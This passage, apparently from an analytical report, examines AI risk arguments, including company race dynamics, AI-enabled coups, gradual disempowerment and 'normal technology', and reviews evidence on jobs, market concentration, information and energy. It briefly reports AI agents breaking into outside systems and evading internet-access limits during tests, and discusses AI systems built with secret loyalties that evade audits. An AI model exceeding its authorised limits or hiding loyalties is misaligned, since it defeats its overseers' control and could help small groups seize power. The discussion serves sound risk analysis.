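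Skipping the tests also adds a 5% chance of an accident that would cost $1 trillion, of which the company itself would bear $100 billion. The company's expected loss is $5 billion, so it skips the tests, although the expected loss to everyone is $50 billion. Its rival reasons the same way and skips them too. Each company has the same even chance of winning as if both had run the tests, but there is now a roughly 10% chance of an accident.

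The third step of the argument is the easiest to dispute, because careful companies don't always lose. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare transport with social media. When a vehicle fails, people can usually trace the harm to the product, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. Harm from a social media feed is much harder to prove, and social media companies did race. TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely more on recommendations, and regulators were slow to respond.

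Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. If they are right, competition is most dangerous where harm is hard to trace. Incident databases are also weakest there.

Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried about races between countries. They argue that a country that adopts unsafe AI will suffer most of the accidents itself, as with nuclear power, which provoked a public backlash in many countries but no arms race. This is a good argument about accidents, but it doesn't cover weapons, and their essay explicitly leaves out military AI.

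### How AI companies behaved in 2026

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that promise, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under its new policy, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This fits the argument closely, since Anthropic's promised caution now depends on its rivals' progress. But the change alone doesn't show that Anthropic removed any safeguards or that its systems became less safe.

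A few months later, AI companies did stop some of their work, after their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios. It kept its largest planned run of trial-and-error training on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

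OpenAI went further in September, after another agent evaded limits on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that the company would pause all other training, evaluation and running of its most capable models that involved tool use. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

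These decisions refute the claim that competition prevents any company from stopping. They are weaker evidence against the more modest claim that competition makes companies less careful. The August pauses came after alarming events that outsiders could trace to particular companies, which is when a company has most to lose by carrying on. OpenAI and Anthropic also held back at around the same time, so neither risked falling far behind the other. The shelved release is better evidence against the modest claim, because OpenAI gave up a product after its own tests, even though Google announced a new flagship model two days after the news came out.

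Later statements suggest that the companies see competition as an obstacle. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating globally. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Coordinating the pace requires other companies to take part, but Meta's Mark Zuckerberg soon implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. On 29 September six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and has no legal force.

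### Rulers who need fewer people

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let a very small group seize a country. Their reasoning starts from the number of people a ruler normally needs:

1. To take or keep power, a leader needs soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate.
2. Those people can refuse, resign, leak plans or change sides, which limits what the leader can do.
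3. AI systems become able to do enough of their work.
4. Unlike the people they replace, the systems obey whoever controls them.
5. A few people can then rule against the wishes of nearly everyone else.

Even if AI replaced only some of the soldiers a coup needs, it could remove an important protection, which is the chance that someone who knows about the plot will expose it. Suppose each person who knows has an independent 1% chance of doing so. A plot that needs 500 people has a 0.7% chance of staying secret (0.99 to the power of 500), while one that needs 20 people has an 82% chance. These figures are only illustrative, because real plotters influence one another.

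*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a second protection. A government can't badly mistreat the population it recruits its police and army from, because those forces might overthrow it or stand aside while someone else does. If machines did the policing and fighting, the government would have less reason to care what that population thought of it.

Much depends on whether the systems would obey. A developer could train them to refuse illegal orders, and an army would presumably test them before giving them weapons. Davidson and colleagues reply that someone senior at an AI company could build in a secret loyalty that the tests don't detect. They recommend auditing systems for hidden loyalties and buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. These precautions seem sensible, but the outcome isn't inevitable, because the fourth step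 fails if enough people outside the leader's control can inspect what the systems will do.

Competition could make armies less cautious about buying unreliable equipment, so the third step is more plausible than some readers may think. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote the American defence official Bob Work, who expected to give weapons more autonomy only if adversaries did so first and gained an advantage from fighting at "machine speed".

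### Losing influence gradually

A loss of control need not involve a coup, or anyone who wants power. Kulveit and colleagues set out their argument in six claims, which reduce to five steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy.
2. They also serve people because they depend on human labour and cooperation.
3. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in most roles, and organisations that keep using people lose out to those that don't.
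4. Institutions lose a reason to serve people, while people lose the wages and bargaining power they would need to insist on it.
5. Each institution's drift makes the others worse, until people can no longer influence what happens to them.

The economy shows how important the second step is. Workers have received about 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. Most people have money because businesses need their work, and that money gives businesses a reason to make what people want.

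Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people could be richer than they are today, living on investments or government payments, but have almost no say in what the economy produces or what the state does. Nobody would have a loss to report to an incident database. In "absolute disempowerment", AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy appears wealthy.

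The disputed part of the argument is how far institutions serve people because they need them. As evidence that this need matters, Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states, which live off oil or similar income rather than taxes and tend to be less answerable to their citizens. Norway, an obvious counterexample, was already a democracy when it found oil and remained one as it grew rich. This suggests that strong institutions can survive after a state stops depending on its citizens economically, if people build them beforehand, which makes the argument less fatalistic but doesn't refute it.

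*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for modelling only the feedback that makes things worse and treating the public as onlookers, when people might notice the harm and resist. In 1811 and 1812 the Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed the machines that threatened their jobs, and farm workers later destroyed threshing machines. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike for limits on the use of AI. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union, for example, has stronger traditions of job protection and social security than the United States.

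Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this, arguing that defending one institution can weaken another. For example, if the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could eat, but they would rely on a government that no longer needed their taxes. They also think AI-assisted policing could stop protests before they became effective.

Jedlička's objection is still strong for the early stages. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, as Hollywood's studios needed their writers. The objection would be weak if the third step were complete. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed while AI is a poor substitute for people, and the outcome depends on whether people organise in time. Kulveit and colleagues are persuasive about the pressures, but much less so about the claim that the result would be global and permanent.

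### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

Gradual change could also end in a sudden collapse. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts "decisive" risk, an abrupt large-scale event such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, with "accumulative" risk. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken institutions over time until another shock causes an irreversible collapse.

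Suppose deepfakes have left voters unable to agree on basic facts, automation has made millions of people poorer, and repeated cyberattacks have damaged trust in banks. A bank failure that a healthy country could survive might then set off a run on every bank, and a government that nobody believed would be unable to calm people down.

Kasirzadeh's account differs from gradual disempowerment, in which the economy may keep growing and nothing need collapse. It also connects the two records more closely than the other arguments do. If harms can accumulate into catastrophe, then the fraud and disinformation that fill the incident databases may contribute to society-wide risk, as well as compete with it for researchers' attention. But they may not build up this way, because societies also repair damage. Jedlička raises the same objection to this account, that it leaves out resistance.

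### The case for acting early

All four arguments describe harms that few people would report as incidents while the harms were developing. Researchers have three main reasons for working on such harms before there are incidents to study.

Some outcomes would be very difficult to reverse. After a car crash, engineers are free to improve the next car, but citizens who had lost control of their army wouldn't have the same freedom to correct the mistake. This reason applies less to some other society-wide risks. A government can compensate people who lose their jobs, and a court can break up a monopoly, though neither remedy is quick or complete.

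Institutions also take a long time to build. If a country needs six years to create a competent regulator, and a harm becomes irreversible four years after its first clear sign, a government that waits for that sign will have its regulator two years too late. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that society has had more than a century to develop standards for transport, and that in the early decades of the car nobody considered safety the manufacturer's responsibility. International agreements are even harder to reach. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued for starting on them in a period of relative calm, so that governments wouldn't have to work out how to negotiate in the middle of a crisis.

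Finally, companies have weaker reasons to prevent harms that fall on other people, a problem economists call moral hazard. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues thought the developers of general-purpose AI and the bodies that govern it were most responsible for dealing with AI risks, but users and the public were most exposed to them.

Lawsuits can correct it for small harms but work less well for very large ones. In the earlier example of the race, a company that had to pay the full $1 trillion for its accident would face an expected loss of $50 billion and would run the tests. But a company worth only $500 billion can't pay more than that, so its expected loss is $25 billion, less than the $30 billion it gains by skipping the tests. The threat of a lawsuit would not be enough, so someone would have to require the tests in advance.

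None of this shows that early rules will be good ones. Jedlička gives the example of American railways, which used more than twenty incompatible track gauges before the Civil War. Once companies had laid the track, changing it was expensive. An early decision can prevent this kind of problem, but it can also make a mistake hard to undo.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) gives the example of encryption. The American government restricted encryption software because criminals could use it, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. The government lifted the restrictions after court rulings and a change of policy, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

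Acting early is easiest to justify for measures that are useful under many different forecasts or easy to undo. Examples include training regulators, collecting evidence and requiring companies to disclose what they know. Early bans are harder to justify when they depend on one prediction being right.

### The view that AI is a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology" offers the fullest alternative to forecasts of catastrophe. It argues that AI will remain a tool under human control and will change economies over decades, and that governments should make policy on that basis. The paper also counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

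"AI as Normal Technology" separates inventing a new AI method from developing products and from adopting them. Invention can be very fast while adoption is slow. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for productivity, because factory owners gained little by attaching an electric motor to an old factory. To benefit, they had to redesign the building around the production line, and then change how they trained and managed workers.

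Narayanan and Kapoor see signs of the same delay with AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Of about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Safety is a major reason for the delay. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. It based its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

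They also think institutions adapt. After automated trading contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010, regulators added curbs that halt trading when prices move too fast. American state legislatures considered 700 AI bills in 2024 and passed dozens.

If adoption is this slow, the arguments about coups and gradual disempowerment are much less urgent, because both require AI to replace most of the people who now do the work. The arguments about structure and competition are less affected, because they can apply even to a product that hardly anyone has adopted, like the one the engineers at Uber were working on.

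Narayanan and Kapoor, the best-known critics of catastrophic forecasts, support much of the emphasis in the MIT taxonomy's socioeconomic and environmental domain. They think that if AI is a normal technology, then inequality, job losses, concentrated power, mass surveillance and the erosion of democracy matter far more than catastrophic risks, because people and companies will use AI to pursue their own interests. They doubt that these harms would threaten humanity's survival, but call them "extremely serious".

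Narayanan and Kapoor want researchers and governments to treat "speculative" risks, meaning those that may turn out to be zero, differently from other risks. In early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either going to hit or not, and further measurements settled the question. Nuclear war is different, because no measurement taken today could settle whether it will happen. They class catastrophe caused by AI systems with goals of their own as a speculative risk, like the asteroid.

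### Replies and later statements

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the essay's claims, including that AI will be adopted slowly, that the speed of AI progress is limited, and that speculative risks should have low priority.

The objection to the last of these seems right. Until astronomers had their measurements, a 2% chance of an impact was as good a reason to prepare as any other 2% chance. The distinction shows that research is valuable, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, since they want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major goal. But the distinction doesn't justify delaying preparation, particularly if the research might not produce an answer in time.

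The evidence on adoption is more mixed than either side suggests. Organisations change slowly, but their employees can start using a chatbot in an afternoon. Sullivan & Cromwell's defective court motion reached a judge without any change in how the legal profession is organised. The sepsis tool also fits poorly with the claim that safety concerns delay adoption, because hospitals were already using it when its failures came to light. The figures on working hours are more than two years old.

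Narayanan and Kapoor have warned against reading too much into single events. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they found it strange that people had moved towards their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them. By the same reasoning, one impressive model shouldn't move people away from it. According to a participant in the online discussion *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, Narayanan has also said that he would change his mind if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. This commitment is useful, though people could disagree for a long time about whether an assistant that sometimes exceeds its instructions counts as working.

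Kapoor and Narayanan qualify this argument in a 2026 essay replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, whose own essay, *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), asks whether AI is normal. Thompson accepted their view of jobs but thought that the dangers of cyberattacks and biological weapons justified extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. Slow adoption therefore protects workers better than it protects hospitals and power grids, and the case for calm about misuse needs a different basis.

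They favor resilience, meaning the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They argue that keeping powerful models out of the wrong hands would gain only a few months, because freely available models soon catch up with the best ones. They would rather pay people to find security flaws, help schools and hospitals defend their networks, and check orders for synthetic DNA. These measures work whether or not an attacker uses AI.

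Restricting advanced AI to a few approved companies might keep it away from terrorists, but it would concentrate power in those companies, which is the danger in the third argument. Making AI widely available would spread that power, but nobody could withdraw a model that turned out to be dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that governments can find a compromise that protects equally well against misuse and concentrated power.

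Even a few months could matter if defenders used them well, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that limited delays can help. Resilience presents a more serious difficulty because it requires governments to pass laws, fund local services and coordinate many agencies. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the American federal government is not known for doing this competently, and that its efforts so far have been "underwhelming". Their alternative to extraordinary intervention therefore depends on governments avoiding the weak and slow oversight that researchers list as governance failure.

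## What statistics on jobs, market power, information and energy show

Payroll records and electricity statistics can reveal society-wide harm that isn't in incident databases because there was no specific event to record. These data alone can't show that AI caused the harm, so researchers also have to estimate what would have happened without AI.

### Why it is hard to isolate AI's effects

A control group provides that estimate. In a drug trial, researchers randomly give patients either the drug or a dummy pill. The two groups are alike on average in everything else, so if more of the treated patients recover, the drug is probably the reason.

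Researchers can't randomly assign AI to companies across an economy. Companies that use AI also differ in other ways from those that don't, so comparing them may not isolate the effect of AI. Infobae's *El desempleo de los graduados universitarios en EE. UU. no empeora* (2026) reports that, according to Anders Humlum, an economist at the University of Chicago, the firms spending most on AI subscriptions are also hiring most. AI may be creating jobs at these firms, or growing firms may buy more software and hire more staff.

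AI can also affect companies that don't use it. Suppose two rivals have 100 employees each. One adopts AI, wins customers from the other and ends up with 95 employees, while its rival shrinks to 80. Together they have lost 25 jobs, but a comparison of the two would suggest that AI protects employment, because the adopter has 15 more employees than its rival.

The problem gets worse as AI spreads, because once nearly every employer uses it, researchers can compare only heavy use with light use and cannot detect any effect common to both. If AI lowered pay by 8% in the occupations it affected most and by 5% everywhere else, the comparison would show only the 3-point difference, not the 5% fall shared by all occupations.

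### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from the American payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used ADP's records to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how exposed their tasks are to automation by language models and divided them into five groups. They then compared workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups with a control group of workers the same age in the other three.

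Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of young workers fell by about 11% in the occupations more exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the others. Young employment in the more exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (89 is 19% less than 110).

In a second comparison, the number of workers aged 35 to 49 in the exposed occupations grew by about 10%, when it should have fallen if those occupations were simply in decline. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy, and young people were not leaving exposed jobs at a higher rate than before. Employers were instead hiring fewer young people, which produces no dismissals to report.

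The 19% is a gap between exposed jobs and a control group, not the share of jobs that AI has destroyed. Part of the gap comes from growth in the control group, and some of that growth may be people who would otherwise have taken exposed jobs. For example, if there were 100 young programmers and 100 young electricians, and ten of the programmers had become electricians instead, there would be 90 programmers and 110 electricians, a gap of 18% with everyone still in work. In the ADP sample, total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by only about 2%, although it grew in every older age group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no meaningful change in how often workers switched between more and less exposed occupations, but that measure doesn't count people who chose a different first job.

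The strongest sign that AI is involved in the decline in young workers' employment comes from how people use it. Anthropic publishes data on which tasks people bring to its chatbot, Claude, and whether they hand over the whole task or work on it with Claude's help. Employment of young workers fell most in occupations where people tended to hand tasks over, with no similar decline where they used Claude mainly for help. The data come from one company's product, but a general slump in office work would not obviously produce this pattern.

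Other results give less support to an AI explanation. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halved the difference to 9 points. Adjusting also for remote work and interest rates reduced it to 8 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 19 points to a rise of 3.

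Whether to adjust for education depends on why education matters. If language models are good at what universities teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. If the pandemic left graduates less well prepared for work, it removes an effect that could be mistaken for AI's. The payroll data can't be used to tell these effects apart, because occupations highly exposed to AI also tend to employ many graduates.

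The pandemic also complicates the comparison. Exposed occupations did unusually well in 2020 and then lost their advantage, so some of the later decline could have been a return to normal. But they were back at roughly their 2018–2019 position by November 2022, and a return to normal doesn't explain why they kept falling for more than three years after that.

A bigger problem is that the gap is much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a government survey of households, and the interval around the smaller figure includes zero. ADP's clients are larger than the average employer, and the sample overrepresents people in exposed occupations. The 19% is therefore a poor estimate for the United States as a whole. However, the comparison stops in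 2024, so it can't show whether the gap has since widened nationally as it has at ADP's clients.

### Remote work and unemployment

Working from home could also explain why employers want fewer beginners, since new staff are harder to supervise at a distance and may learn more slowly. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, tested this with records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When they looked at AI and remote work separately, a large increase (two standard deviations) in an occupation's exposure to either went with a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When they estimated both together, the effect of remote work remained and most of the effect of AI disappeared.

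The effects of AI and remote work are difficult to separate because both affect the same occupations. Software developers rank near the top for both AI exposure and ability to work from home, and electricians rank near the bottom. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.77, where 1 would mean they were identical. Most of the useful information therefore comes from exceptions, such as receptionists, who are exposed to AI but can't easily work from home, and family therapists, who can work from home but are less exposed to AI.

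Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations more exposed to AI, whether or not people could do the work from home. When they applied Lambert and Schindler's method to the ADP data as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. The two studies probably disagree because their data differ. Lambert and Schindler used online career profiles and accounted for each position's seniority, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payrolls and had to treat young workers as junior ones.

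The timing of the fall in junior hiring gives some support to each side. The Harvard economist David Deming dates its start to about six months before ChatGPT's release and suspects remote work, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). On that dating, ChatGPT can't have started the decline. But the ADP gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, and it would be odd for the move to remote work alone to have a growing effect years later. Lambert and Schindler don't rule out strong effects of AI, and both causes may contribute.

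If AI were shutting graduates out of work altogether, their unemployment rate should rise. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the monthly American household survey behind the official unemployment figures to study graduates aged 22 to 25 who had left education. They concentrated on June, July and August, when this group's unemployment rate is normally almost two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. The rate in summer 2026 was 7.3%, according to Infobae, within the 6.3% to 7.8% range of the previous four summers.

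Fairlie and Wu found that unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly relative to either older graduates or young people without degrees. Official figures leave out people who want a job but aren't actively looking for one. Counting them added nearly two points to the rate, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026.

This result is compatible with the ADP gap. A graduate who hoped to be a programmer and now works in a café doesn't add to the unemployment rate, although her pay and prospects may be much worse. Surveys can also miss moderate effects. In a random sample of 1,000 graduates, a 7.3% unemployment rate would have a margin of error of about 1.6 points, so a real increase of one point could easily go undetected. Fairlie and Wu also think 2026 may be the first year in which enough workplaces used AI for an effect to be measurable.

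### Evidence from other countries

In Germany, the ifo Institute, an economic research centre, found that full-time employment of people aged 20 to 24 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 14% between mid-2022 and early 2026, from about 279,000 to 239,000. Employment of older people in these occupations rose slightly, according to ABC Color's *Los jóvenes, los primeros en notar el impacto de la IA* (2026). The institute's researchers say they adjusted for remote work and population trends but can't rule out other causes. A French study found a similar pattern in hiring. Permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 have fallen by 28.3% since late 2022 in the most exposed occupations, compared with 7.5% in the least exposed, according to Bertheau's *Après ChatGPT, moins d’embauches pour les juniors, quels risques pour l’avenir ?* (2026).

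By contrast, Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, found no disproportionate effect on young people across the 27 member states. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports that the hiring rate for young people fell from 17.9% in 2022 to 15.9% in 2025, while the rate for people aged 30 to 49 fell from 10.2% to 8.9%. In relative terms, the fall was slightly larger for the older group (13% against 11%).

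In Canada, youth hiring fell more in jobs with little exposure to AI than in jobs AI could more easily replace, the opposite of what replacement by AI would produce. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports that the hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% before ChatGPT's release to 3.3% in 2026 in the less exposed jobs, and from 3.2% to 3% in the more replaceable ones. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, points out that tariffs, immigration and rapid population growth were all affecting Canadian employers at the same time.

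ChatGPT became available in Canada and France at the same time, so its release alone can't explain why their results differ. Employers may have adopted it at different speeds, or the French figures may partly reflect another change in office work. There is good evidence that beginners in occupations exposed to AI are having a harder time in several countries. AI is a plausible contributor, but nobody has yet shown how much of the change it caused.

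### Concentrated markets and political control

Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally among ten firms scores 1,000. American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, estimated that in 2025 Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on access to language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. These three shares alone give

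40² + 27² + 21² = 2,770.

Menlo's exact figures deserve some suspicion because it has invested in Anthropic. But even if the three companies had split their 88% equally, the score would still have been about 2,580.

The market was concentrated, but no company's lead looked secure. By Menlo's estimates, OpenAI's share had been 50% only two years earlier. Prices had not risen either, though higher prices are the harm economists usually expect from concentration. Stanford University's *AI Index Report* (2025) found that the cost of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

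Investment ties make the companies less independent than they appear from their market shares. In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The investors had gained a share of the developers' revenue and some rights to be consulted, and the developers had agreed to spend much of the investment on the investors' computing services.

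Companies also hold a growing share of AI computing power. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz and colleagues estimated that this share rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025 among the AI supercomputers they tracked. Their data covered only about 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, so the exact shares are uncertain. The trend suggests that universities and governments increasingly depend on companies for the most powerful machines.

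Market power is still some way from political control, which is the concern of the stronger arguments about power concentration. A country with one dominant AI supplier and effective courts may be in less danger than a country with five competing suppliers that all equip the same autocrat. A useful measure would cover how many essential public services depend on AI, and whether officials could change suppliers or return to human staff. Market shares give only a rough idea of who might have bargaining power over a government, and can't show whether anyone has used it.

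### Machine-made content and public belief

The marketing company Graphite ran an AI-text detector on 65,000 English-language web articles published between January 2020 and May 2025. By late 2024, the detector classed about half of new articles as AI-generated, though such tools make mistakes. Graphite also found that most articles in Google's search results were written by people, so AI-generated text probably makes up a much smaller share of what people read.

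*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang et al., 2025) estimates the share of AI-assisted text in whole collections of documents by comparing their word frequencies with those of writing from before ChatGPT. By late 2024, the estimated share was about 24% in corporate press releases and 18% in complaints to a US financial regulator. These figures measure the use of AI, not deception, because a complaint that a chatbot helped to write may still be true.

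Experiments show AI-generated material can affect what people think. In *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) showed about 2,000 people in Britain versions of a fabricated video of Barack Obama. The video left more people uncertain than deceived, and the uncertainty reduced their trust in news on social media. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with chatbots. These conversations shifted their opinions by several percentage points on average.

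Random assignment gives these experiments control groups, but people who have agreed to watch a video or talk to a chatbot pay more attention than someone scrolling through a feed. Outside the laboratory, there is no obvious sign of a collapse in trust. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* (2025), which surveyed 48 countries and territories, found that 40% of people trusted most news most of the time, the same as in the two previous years. That average could hide opposite changes, and trust might have recovered without AI. Election deepfakes are evidence that particular falsehoods circulated, but not of their effect on public belief. People encounter plenty of AI-generated content, but society-wide harm to the information environment has not been demonstrated.

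### Electricity use and its costs

Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, roughly 1.5% of the world's total, according to the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025). The estimate for 2025 is 485 TWh, an increase of 17%. Both totals are estimates because many operators don't publish their consumption.

Data centres also stream films, store photographs and run banks' computer systems, so only part of their electricity is for AI. Alex de Vries-Gao (2025), in *Joule*, estimated AI's share from the number of specialised chips that manufacturers could produce and the power each chip draws. He put it at up to about 20% in 2024, which would be 83 TWh. If AI was also responsible for all the growth in data centres' electricity use since then, it used 153 TWh in 2025, or 32% of the total. The share could be higher if AI has replaced other kinds of computing,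 and lower if ordinary services have grown.

The damage depends on how utilities generate the electricity. The extra 70 TWh would add 28 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions at 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, a typical figure for a grid that relies partly on coal and gas. It would add about 2 million tonnes at 30 grams, which nuclear or wind power can achieve. Even the higher figure is less than 0.1% of the world's energy-related emissions. The global percentage is a poor guide to local effects, however, because data centres cluster in a few places.

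The best example is PJM, the electricity market that serves 13 American states and Washington, D.C. Power stations compete in auctions to be paid for being available in future years, and customers bear the cost. Monitoring Analytics, the market's independent monitor, recalculated the auction for 2025–2026 without existing and forecast demand from data centres and found that the cost would have been $9.3 billion (63%) lower.

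There is no PJM without data centres to compare with, so the recalculation took the place of a control group. This works because the auction follows known rules, whereas nobody knows what rules govern how a whole labour market or a country's public opinion responds to AI. The extra cost is about $140 for each of the region's roughly 67 million people. This is a clear case of diffuse harm to customers, although power companies received the money and the calculation covers all data centres, not only those that run AI.

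### How far the evidence goes

| Subject | Finding | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Young employment in exposed occupations is 19% behind in the ADP sample, but graduate unemployment has not spiked | Measured change with disputed cause |
| Market power | A few firms dominate spending on language models, but prices have fallen and there is no good measure of political control | No measured harm yet |
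| Information | About half of new web articles in one sample appeared machine-written, but average trust in news was stable to 2025 | No measured harm yet |
| Energy | Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 and raised the cost of power in one large American market | Measured harm, with AI's share uncertain |

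## What the absence of a catastrophe so far can show

Researchers also warn of AI catastrophes far larger than anything in these statistics. Critics call the warnings speculative because no such catastrophe has happened. The strength of that objection depends on how unlikely it would be to have seen no catastrophe so far if the warnings were right, and simple probability can give a rough estimate of this. This section uses the MIT expert panel's definition of "catastrophe", which is harm such as over 1 million deaths or over $100 billion in losses.

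### The highest risk that four quiet years allow

Almost four years have passed since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Suppose that each year carried the same chance of a catastrophe, p, regardless of what happened in the other years. The chance of four quiet years in a row is then (1 − p)⁴. By a common convention, a value of p is compatible with the evidence at the 95% level if it gives four quiet years at least a 5% chance. The highest such value is

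p = 1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.53.

Four years without a catastrophe can't rule out a yearly chance of up to about 53%. That figure is an upper limit, and the true chance could be close to zero. Ten years without a catastrophe would lower the limit to 26%, and it would take 299 years to bring it below 1%.

Medical researchers have the same problem when a drug trial finds no serious side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how many patients the trial followed, for how long, and how thoroughly anyone looked for harm. Thoroughness matters for AI too. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city survey in which nobody reports a burglary, which is much better evidence of safety if 99% of residents answered than if 10% did.

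Everyone would notice a sudden disaster that killed a million people, even if investigators disagreed about AI's part in it. The nearest candidate so far is the war between Russia and Ukraine. In *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, Neil Thompson quotes an expert who believed that AI-enhanced drones had caused between 1,000 and 100,000 additional casualties in that war, which is at most a tenth of the million-death threshold.

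Diffuse financial losses could pass $100 billion without anyone noticing, so the 53% limit applies only to catastrophes that people would recognise as such.

### How far the record should change anyone's mind

The limit doesn't show which of the remaining possibilities is more believable. Bayes' rule does this by comparing how well each one predicted the evidence. In words, the odds between two hypotheses after some evidence are the odds beforehand, multiplied by how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. If H is a high risk, L is a low risk and E is the evidence, then

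P(H | E) / P(L | E) = [P(H) / P(L)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | L)],

where P(H | E) means the probability of H given E.

Suppose someone thinks the yearly chance of a catastrophe is equally likely to be 2.2% or 0.1%. Over five years, a 2.2% yearly chance comes to about 10.5%, close to the 10% that the MIT panel's estimates reached or exceeded for 18 of its 24 risks. A 0.1% yearly chance comes to 0.5%, slightly above the highest of the earlier forecasts that Saeri and colleagues cite.

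Four years without a catastrophe had a probability of 91.5% if the annual risk is 2.2% (0.978⁴) and 99.6% if it is 0.1% (0.999⁴). Someone who began by considering the two equally likely should therefore lower their belief in the higher risk from 50% to 48%. It would take about a century without a catastrophe to bring that belief down to 10%.

The record is much more informative about bolder predictions. After the same four years without a catastrophe, someone who had considered annual risks of 50% and 0.1% equally likely should give the higher one only a 6% chance of being right. Anyone who made or believed a forecast in 2022 that catastrophe was likely within a year or two should now have far less confidence in the reasoning behind it.

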